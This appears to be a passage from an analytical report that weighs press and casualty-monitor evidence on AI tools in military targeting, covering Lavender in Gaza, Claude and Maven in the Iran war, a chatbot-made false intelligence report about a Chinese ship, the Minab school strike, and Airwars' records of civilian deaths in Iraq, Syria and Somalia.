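The IDF responds that its standing procedures never allow a software suggestion to be the sole basis for a target. The officers were describing what they did on shift, so the two accounts could both be accurate if their unit ignored the procedures. But the officers also said that their superiors had approved the shortcut, and the army denies that.

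Later reporting has strengthened the claim about civilian deaths more than the claims about Lavender itself. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. That matches the higher of the two figures the officers gave. Such a limit could be consistent with the individual assessments the army describes, if commanders really made them. One of the officers, A., said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". In either case, commanders set the limit, and it did not depend on how accurate the list was.

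Human Rights Watch assessed the army's digital tools in September 2024 and concluded that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations, which could increase the danger to civilians. The assessment adds technical and legal criticism, but it drew partly on published press accounts of how soldiers used the tools, so it does not independently confirm the 20-second or 10 per cent figures.

### How far the Israeli sources support one another

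Six people's accounts of the same practice would be strong evidence for it if they had seen it in different units, but weaker if they had all been in one room or had heard the same story. +972 Magazine protects its sources by saying little about where they served, so it is hard for readers to tell how independent they were. The Guardian's coverage adds no witnesses, because the magazine had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

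The officers' accounts differ on timing. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after only a week or two, mainly to save munitions. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, and one said that the expansion to tens of thousands of names came some weeks after that. If E. is right about the dates, far fewer strikes could have followed the 20-second check than one might infer from the figure of 37,000.

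Sources also disagree about how much the army knew about the civilians inside the houses. In 2023 a source told +972 Magazine that the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". B. later said that in the first week officers did not really count the people in each house, because they could not tell who was there. Such disagreements make it less likely that the sources rehearsed a common story, but they also mean that no single account should represent the whole campaign.

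The officers' motives were mixed. B. said he agreed to speak partly because he thought killing so many Palestinians would endanger Israelis in the long run. But he defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another officer thought the margin of error was acceptable for junior militants because checking each one would take too much time. A third admitted that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

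Such an admission deserves some weight, since the speaker gains little by inventing it. But an officer who helped to bomb family homes may find that easier to live with if a machine chose the names. The reporter on the 2023 investigation disclosed in the article that an air strike had killed 21 members of a close friend's family. The army also has an interest in protecting its soldiers and commanders from accusations of war crimes.

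### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The American reports of 2026 give much less detail about how people used the software. Early in the year, journalists reported that US forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that those reports and a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon set off a worldwide debate about AI in war.

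"Used in the raid" could mean, for example, that a planner asked Claude to translate intercepted messages or to summarize a hundred pages about the guards' routine in two. Claude would not have decided whom to capture in either case, but a mistranslation could still have sent soldiers to the wrong door.

US staff used Claude through Maven during the campaign in Iran. Air Force Times relays a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Other insiders reportedly said that Claude summarised intelligence and did not choose targets.

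These accounts can both be true. Maven's older tools could produce coordinates without Claude. Generating a coordinate may also mean either calculating the exact position of a missile shed that analysts had chosen months earlier or proposing the shed as a target in the first place. An error in calculating the position could put a bomb on the building next door. Even with accurate coordinates, a bomb could hit a furniture workshop if the software had wrongly proposed it as a target.

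The assurance that Claude only summarised offers limited comfort, because its summaries could leave out a vital sentence, as Grok's could, and could also narrow the choice of targets. If an analyst gives Claude reports on forty suspected missile sites and asks for a single page, and the page covers only ten, the analyst still makes the choice, but only from those ten.

Former military officials and people familiar with "aspects of the bombing campaign" told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame for the strike on the elementary school in Minab. They may have been right, but someone who knows one aspect of a campaign, such as how planners assigned aircraft, may know nothing about what a language model wrote in a target folder. The sources may also have had reasons to speak. The article appeared on 18 March, when critics were blaming AI for the deaths, and a person who had bought, built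 or relied on the software would have wanted to correct them.

Even a complete and honest description of what Claude did would not show how often it was wrong. To measure that, someone would have to compare a fair sample of its summaries with the original reports and count what it had left out or made up. An analyst who used Claude every day and never saw it make a serious mistake still would not know its error rate, because omissions are hard to notice without rereading the reports.

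### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September, describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what four people familiar with the episode told the two CNN reporters. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

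The military began preparing an interception. Two of the four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air. One source said the affair "almost started a war". Officials called off the operation after looking more closely at the underlying intelligence.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers trust standard reports partly because an analyst normally has to assess the sources before writing one. Here the chatbot's conclusion appeared in the standard format without that assessment, and readers elsewhere in the military had little reason to suspect it. An earlier check of the original intelligence could have caught the error before any aircraft launched.

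The case also supports the official argument that people remain in control, because people stopped the operation. It would support that argument better if the public knew why they looked again. They may have followed a rule that requires a second look before boarding a foreign ship, which would probably work again, or one sceptical officer may have happened to ask where the claim came from.

With four sources, it is unlikely that one person invented the episode, but the same two reporters relayed all four accounts. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the best-supported finding is that the intelligence did not support the chatbot's conclusion, although one source called the report "entirely false". Schuler does not name the chatbot, so the story is not evidence against any particular company's model.

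Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, which CNN connected with the report, responded to the network's questions. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senators soon asked for an investigation. Their letter cited public reporting and added no witness to CNN's four. It referred only to a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning that the model may have made the claim up. Government inspectors could add a good deal of evidence by comparing the manifest, the analyst's questions, the chatbot's answers and the finished report.

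Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many other intelligence reports analysts wrote with AI that spring. One serious error in twenty reports would be alarming, but one in twenty thousand might compare well with analysts working alone. Journalists are also far more likely to hear about a false report if it sends aircraft towards a Chinese ship. If a false report only moved a warehouse up a target list, and nobody checked it before the strike, perhaps no insider would know that anything had gone wrong.

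## The Minab school strike: what is known about the cause

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and videos of the smoke were circulating by noon.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Public knowledge of the cause comes mainly from satellite images and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The officials broadly agree that US intelligence still treated the building as part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, years after it had become a school. They disagree about how much AI had to do with the mistake.

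### The morning of the strike

The Iranian school week begins on Saturday, and the pupils were already inside when bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father offered a lift to two younger relatives, who told him their own father was coming, so he left with only his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

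The provincial governor said the missiles struck at about 10:45, but witnesses gave later times. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes a father who reached the school at around 11:20 and was waiting outside the front door when the first missile hit. According to Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian casualties, an injured teacher said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and a second followed in less than a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal had moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion and that the second missile hit that area. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes on the school. The Associated Press could not establish the number, but its satellite analysis found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

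Eight munitions experts told the Washington Post that a video showed a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile, striking a building near the school. Smoke was already rising from the area of the school, so the video does not show the missile that destroyed the school. Just Security reports that experts who examined pictures of fragments thought they were consistent with a Tomahawk, and that no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate the missile.

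President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. By mid-March a preliminary US assessment pointed to an American missile, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation had begun. In Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026), a person familiar with the preliminary findings says CENTCOM used coordinates based on outdated data from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The government had still not formally accepted responsibility in July, when Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike.

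### How many people died

Published totals vary because many articles repeat early figures from Iranian state media, which Iranian officials later revised.

| Deaths | Who gave the figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| At least 108 | Hospital doctors on the day, who thought it an undercount | Associated Press, from a Minab resident |
| At least 165 | US public radio in March | Michigan Public |
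| 168 | Iranian state media, soon after the strike | Associated Press |
| At least 175 | Iranian state media, by 11 March | Washington Post |
| 156, including 120 pupils | The Minab county prosecutor, in April | Airwars |
| 157 to 168, including at least 123 children | Airwars, from its own research | Associated Press and Airwars |

The prosecutor's count and the Airwars count are the most trustworthy because both rest on lists of names. The prosecutor's total of 156 consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and an unborn child. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of his 156 names. Iranian negotiators and footballers have used the number 168 as a symbol, so the prosecutor had little propaganda reason to report a lower one.

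Many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils. The boys used the ground floor and the girls the floor above. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites Iranian state media for another common figure, 168 children and 14 adults. The 168 is probably an earlier death toll misreported as the number of children.

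### How a school stayed on the target list

Several people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school building was on a US target list. The missiles did not hit the school by missing the base next door.

The school had once belonged to the base. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes a 2013 satellite image showing a single compound and a 2016 image showing a fence and a separate entrance for the school. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the Associated Press to about 2017, so by all these accounts the school had been separate for at least eight years when the war began. Blue and pink murals on its walls were visible in satellite images, and an image from December 2025 shows dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard. The school also had a website, and online maps labelled it correctly.

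Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers, and the school belonged to a network set up for families close to the Guard and other state institutions. Neither these ties nor the base next door makes a school a military objective.

The DIA maintains a database of thousands of potential targets. Each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" (BE) number and one agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that responsibility for Minab probably fell to either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA. Many DIA analysts work inside CENTCOM, and the same person thought the volume of targets could have overwhelmed them.

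The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the technology behind these entries. The main database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The move to an automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

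In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building in Minab had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. A US official told the Associated Press that the information did not spread far enough between agencies, and that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

Staff then reviewed the site several more times without changing the entry. The public accounts do not explain why. The reviewers may have checked whether the Guard still used the base, which it did, without checking each building inside the old boundary.

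Old satellite pictures cannot be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall was there by then, and a picture from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings. Staff may have had a poorer picture, or trusted the label and barely looked. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who did not compare current pictures with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

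How the building was labelled is also uncertain. One person told the Washington Post that it was listed as a factory and approved for attack. Another knew of an arms depot among the targets in the area but could not say whether officials had confused it with the school. Cohen's sources said officials believed the site was a naval base. The label would have affected how a reviewer interpreted the site, because someone expecting a naval base might mistake the lines where pupils assemble for a parade ground.

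### The last chances to catch the mistake

The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to reverify outdated intelligence, according to a July CNN report cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Messages to senior officials said that intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. Commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

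In a letter to Hegseth and Admiral Cooper a week after that report, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) repeated the claims about the warnings and the 2019 note. They attributed both claims to the press, so the letter does not independently confirm either.

Commanders could also have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, an optional step in the targeting cycle. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official said skipping the step would be unthinkable for strikes on the opening day of a campaign. But three people who know the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have had fresh vetting, given the operation's speed and scale. In the last weeks before the war, planners had added hundreds of new locations that also needed analysts' time.

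The most detailed account of the final days comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review. The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation. Its headline is overstated, since the Pentagon has published no finding and the officials listed AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite pictures and staff cuts.

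According to the officials, the civilian harm team at CENTCOM had shrunk from ten people to one, as part of cuts across the Pentagon, and no civilian harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike. In March, CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied reports that only one person was assigned to the work, but he gave no other number.

The no-strike list might have stopped the attack if the school had been on it. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after Hegseth cut the office. Even a full team might not have reviewed the school in Minab in time, but its job, unlike that of the target developers, was to look for civilians.

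The officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes. If the staff relied on the software to spot stale data, they had less reason to look for it themselves.

### The investigation and the missing assessment

US forces normally assess the damage from a notable strike in three stages. Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two within a week, which was enough to indicate that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources said no one had ordered that stage by early July. A US official said the formal investigation replaced it and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the three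 sources disagreed and said the DIA's work could have served as evidence.

The sources also suggested a political motive. In 2025, a third-stage assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that they were "obliterated", and the director of the DIA later lost his job. The sources said senior leaders did not want that to happen again.

A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. CENTCOM then held on to it. The US official said the report was delayed because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved many possible missteps. But one of the sources complained that CENTCOM had "locked down" the investigation, and only a handful of officers could see what service members had said in interviews. Those interviews could have helped commanders still choosing targets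 in Iran avoid the same mistake.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the findings to be released before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the findings were still unreleased. Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for them.

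### Human error, a bad process or too much trust in software

Albergotti reported in March that people were to blame. He said analysts had missed changes in the satellite pictures, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people can. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings, and a simple internet search might have been enough to identify it.

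Later reports support much of that account, especially the story of the 2019 note. But Albergotti wrote before reports emerged that commanders had bypassed warnings and that staff had expected Maven to find outdated data. His sources may have known how the wrong entry got onto the list but not how staff used the software in the final days. There is also the question of why nobody had set AI to look for the school, if it could have found it easily.

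Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed whether or not it used AI, and that the argument over AI misses this larger failure. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon had begun to build the staff and procedures to prevent such mistakes, but then cut them.

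The later reporting largely supports her argument, since most of the reported failures were in procedure, staffing or records. But she also warns that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster, and that putting a person in the loop does not solve the problem. Her example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew accepted the label despite contradictory data. Crootof calls this automation bias, while O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Both explanations fit the Vincennes case, and both could also apply to Minab.

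Crootof also observes that the law offers little remedy for accidents in war, because criminal liability generally requires that someone acted wilfully. Crust News reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds for regarding the Minab strike as a US war crime, and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

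heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes a reading that combines the human and technical explanations. On this account no language model caused the strike. The trouble began with a database entry that nobody had updated for years, which a system like Maven then processed without enough human review. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor something similar. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that simply copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

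Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first part fairly describes who writes the entries, because the DIA and CENTCOM maintain the database. The second part depends on what the Pentagon had asked Maven to do and what Palantir had told the staff who used it.

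After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan sees this as fixing the gap that investigators described. The change suggests that Palantir considered such a check feasible, but it is not an admission of fault, since companies often add safeguards after accidents even when they were not to blame. No public test shows how many outdated entries the new functions catch, and staff who trust them too much could repeat the mistake.

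People arguing about the cause often conflate three claims about AI, any of which could be true without the others: that it picked the school, that it failed to catch the error, and that the pace it made possible left too little time for review.

### Did AI pick the school?

The evidence for this claim concerns the campaign as a whole. Klare and the Washington Post reported that Maven helped to identify and prioritise targets. The Decoder says that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, about as many as US forces struck that day. As with Stanley's figures for Grok, someone may have credited the software with all of the targets struck.

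None of this reporting traces the targeting of the school to a suggestion by Maven or Claude, and what is known about the site suggests that neither proposed it. The United States had spent decades building target lists for a war with Iran, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site was not already on one. Albergotti's sources said it would have been a planned target, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But they were describing normal practice and may not have seen the file on this target.

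AI could still have played a smaller part in the choice of target. A site can stay on a target list for fifteen years without being attacked, and someone had to choose which targets to hit on the first morning. If Maven ranked the Minab entry highly because it was labelled "naval base", the software would have helped select the school even though it had not originally identified the site as a target. There is no public information on whether this happened.

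The target's nomination record would show who first proposed the building and when. If a person nominated it in 2012, Maven, which began in 2017, cannot have found it. To learn whether the software later moved it up the target list, investigators would need Maven's log of suggestions and rankings for the target's BE number.

### Did AI fail to catch the error?

Maven reportedly did not warn staff about the Minab file, and nobody has publicly contradicted that. Whether the software failed depends on whether it was supposed to find old data. The staff who expected a warning seem to have thought it was, while Palantir says it was not.

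The expectation had some basis, because software can compare an image's date with the current date. Experts also told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. But Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". If the Pentagon never asked for such a check, it is at least as much at fault as the program.

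CNN's sources said that a platform did alert people to old intelligence, but that the warnings were bypassed. The public accounts do not say whether that platform was Maven or a separate tool. If it was Maven, the software gave at least a general warning and commanders overrode it, which would be hard to reconcile with what Bloomberg's officials said. If the alerts appeared in another tool, Maven may have taken in the target without them, and a reviewer who worked only in Maven would not have seen them. The alerts may also have covered so many Iranian targets that nobody thought to ask about Minab in particular.

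The Pentagon was examining whether Maven played a role in the strike, according to Democracy Now!, so the unpublished report may address this. The most useful records would be the requirements in Palantir's contract, the instructions given to users, and a log of every warning that appeared when someone opened the Minab file. The contract would show whether Maven was supposed to check for outdated data, and the log would show whether anyone saw a warning and dismissed it.

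### Did the pace leave too little time for review?

This claim has more support than the other two. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and officials told Bloomberg that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. That is consistent with what CNN's sources said, that commanders ignored warnings to save time, and with what people told the Washington Post, that older targets may not have been vetted again. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". He gave no figure, and nobody has published the review time for Minab.

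It is harder to say how much of the hurry was due to AI. Maven made it practical to prepare so many strikes at once, but commanders chose how many to carry out on the first day.

Lack of time also does not explain why analysts left the entry unchanged in the years before the war, when they reviewed the site more than once without that pressure. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a neglected career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

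Fewer strikes on the first day might not have saved the school either. The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that the Guard's navy was a top target, so a site labeled as naval could easily have made a much shorter target list. A slower campaign would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to check a recent image of the site.

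The file's access log should show who opened it in the weeks before the strike, for how long, and whether they looked at any imagery from after 2019. The pace of the campaign would be a poor explanation for the strike if a reviewer spent an hour on the file and still approved the target, but a much better one if the last review took thirty seconds or nobody opened the file.

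## Outside investigations of strikes and civilian deaths

The Pentagon has not released its target file on Minab. Groups that investigate air strikes from outside start with the strike site and evidence from relatives, neighbours, photographs and local news. They can often establish who died and whose aircraft carried out the strike, but it is much harder to learn how the attackers chose the target or whether software played any part.

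### How Airwars builds a record

Researchers at Airwars read local-language news and social media every day and log each claim that a strike harmed civilians. They then collect and store all the material they can find on the incident, write an account of it and locate it as precisely as the evidence allows, according to Airwars' *Casualty Recording*. The archive holds 12,550 incidents from 12 conflicts.

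In one entry, Airwars records that alleged US strikes killed three women and two children and injured at least 67 people at a wedding in Bandar-e Kuhestak, Iran, between about 9:30 and 10 p.m. on 1 September 2026. It also notes a telecommunications tower about 110 to 130 metres away. The tower may have been the target, but the entry contains no evidence of whether an analyst or a program had proposed it.

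Airwars' *Methodology* describes how staff grade their confidence in each claim. If one Facebook page reports that a drone killed a farmer, and the United States confirms a strike nearby that day, the claim is "weak". A second credible source could raise it to "fair". It becomes "confirmed" only if the attacker accepts responsibility. Staff mark a claim "contested" if sources disagree about who attacked or whether civilians were hurt, and "discounted" if the dead turn out to have been fighters.

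A military can therefore keep the number of confirmed deaths low by admitting very little. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia. AFRICOM's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019, alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded.

Matching a claim to an official announcement can also be difficult. The US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria might count dozens of bombs on one compound as a single strike, and it generally gave the location only as the largest town in the province. A researcher with a photograph of a ruined house may be unable to tell which announced strike hit it.

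Airwars' counts for Yemen can be checked against official findings. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon accepted three Yemeni incidents referred by the group in its report on civilian casualties in 2025. The Pentagon accepted 80 deaths from the strikes on Ras Isa port, where Airwars had counted at least 84, and five at a house in Sanaa, where Airwars had counted three or four. The closeness of these figures suggests that Airwars does not routinely inflate its numbers, although it documented at least 30 incidents in that campaign and the Pentagon accepted only three.

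Airwars also campaigns, and its *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, describes militaries as "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Airwars' record of counting deaths does not make it equally reliable on AI's role in them.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three American troops in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a 20-year-old construction student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi heard noise overhead and stepped outside. A missile hit a parked car a few metres away and killed him. His brother Anmar had to identify the remains.

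Later that month Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, discussed the operation with Bloomberg. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that she said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets, and calls this the first time the US military had said so about individual strikes.

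The military was slower to admit the death. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), which came out of a joint investigation with Airwars, an official report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died. The family received a two-line letter of condolence in January 2025, and another report confirmed the death of one man that July. Anmar says the family received no compensation.

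If Moore's statement covered this strike, al-Rawi's death may be the first civilian death in an AI-assisted attack that any military has acknowledged. When the investigators asked CENTCOM about this, a spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". CENTCOM then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. It added that it had found no errors in the vetting of the target or the estimate of harm to civilians.

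Both answers could be true if the file on the strike contains nothing about software, since an investigator who never asked about AI would find no indication of it. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

Airwars takes the second answer to mean that the military cannot tell whether it used AI in any particular strike, but the quoted words concern only one strike and what Moore meant. Moore's own statement was also imprecise, because image recognition could have found a rocket launcher at one site and contributed nothing at the next. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the answer implied the military was "not keeping a record" of its targeting assessments. She may be right, but a record could exist in an office the spokesperson did not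 ask, such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition.

The family and the public are no better off in either case. If Maven had marked the parked car as a military vehicle, investigators would need the picture, the label and some record of what the analyst did next to find out whether the software was wrong or the analyst had overruled a doubtful result. If an analyst had picked the car without Maven's help, the same records would show that the software was not at fault. Without them, nobody can know whether to correct the model or retrain the analyst.

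The gap also affects research on larger numbers of strikes. To find out whether AI makes strikes safer or more dangerous, researchers have to compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not, and they can't do that if the files don't show which strikes used AI.

Records may have improved since al-Rawi's death. In 2025 the geospatial agency's then-director said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. The label will help a later inquiry only if staff copy it into the target folder and the strike report.

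### The car at Barisha

AI's role is clearer in an October 2019 strike, if a later book is correct. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press through Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which The Intercept published jointly with Airwars, describes what happened next. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the labourers, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm.

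The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the project, so for more than six years the public had no reason to ask about it.

On this account, Maven worked as its designers intended and detected a vehicle that the observers had missed. A test of accuracy would count the detection as a success, although two civilians died after it. If Maven had also missed the vehicle, the labourers might have driven on. The mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat. The commander had reason to worry about an unexplained car at night with troops on the ground nearby. It is unclear from the public account whether the alert included any suggestion that the vehicle was a threat or whether he drew that conclusion alone.

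### Somalia before and after Maven

The same article compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there. Somalia suits this kind of comparison better than most wars. Airwars mainly records strikes that people say harmed civilians, but for US counter-terrorism strikes away from the regular battlefields, it can also record those with no reported civilian harm. For example, Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* has an entry on one such strike near Gobanle in August 2016. Researchers can therefore calculate what share of the strikes harmed civilians.

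In December 2017, Maven reached Baledogle airbase, which US special forces used. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), in the version on Airwars' site, takes the date from Manson's book. The first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone video shot over Somalia, so the landscape should have matched their training data. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

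Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date. The last row below is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
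| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Civilian deaths rose both in total and per strike, but the increase in the number of strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

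Those 19 deaths are weak evidence that strikes became more dangerous, because one or two very bad strikes could have killed that many people. The share of strikes that caused harm rose from about 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

### What else changed in Somalia

The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time as the software. According to the article, as described in Bot Mutiny, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors.

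Delegating approval, one of those changes, may have mattered less than it seems. The Cipher Brief reports that a Pentagon review of confirmed casualties in the war against Islamic State from 2015 to 2017 found that delegation was not a major factor in the increases. However, the Pentagon was judging its own decisions, and in a different war.

Strike totals from later years suggest that presidents affect the number of strikes far more than Maven does. Common Dreams quotes a count of 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 and 51 during Joe Biden's four years in office. Biden's total averages about 13 a year, while the US military was still expanding Maven. After Trump returned and lifted restrictions again, the number rose to a record 124 in 2025, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). These totals do not show whether each strike became more or less dangerous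 to civilians.

Better reporting may also have raised the later death count, because with more people investigating, a death in 2019 was more likely to be recorded than one in 2016. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. In March 2019 Amnesty International reported that five strikes had killed 14 civilians. A month later U.S. Africa Command (2019) announced the results of a review of its strikes since 2017. It had ordered the review partly because of interest from Amnesty and Congress.

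The study's totals also depend on which strikes count as American. Its two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, while Airwars' page on the whole campaign since 2007 gives a minimum of 91. This is probably because the study counts all alleged US strikes, while the page includes only those that the United States declared or that several sources attributed to it. A stricter definition would probably lower the study's figures, possibly by more in one period than the other.

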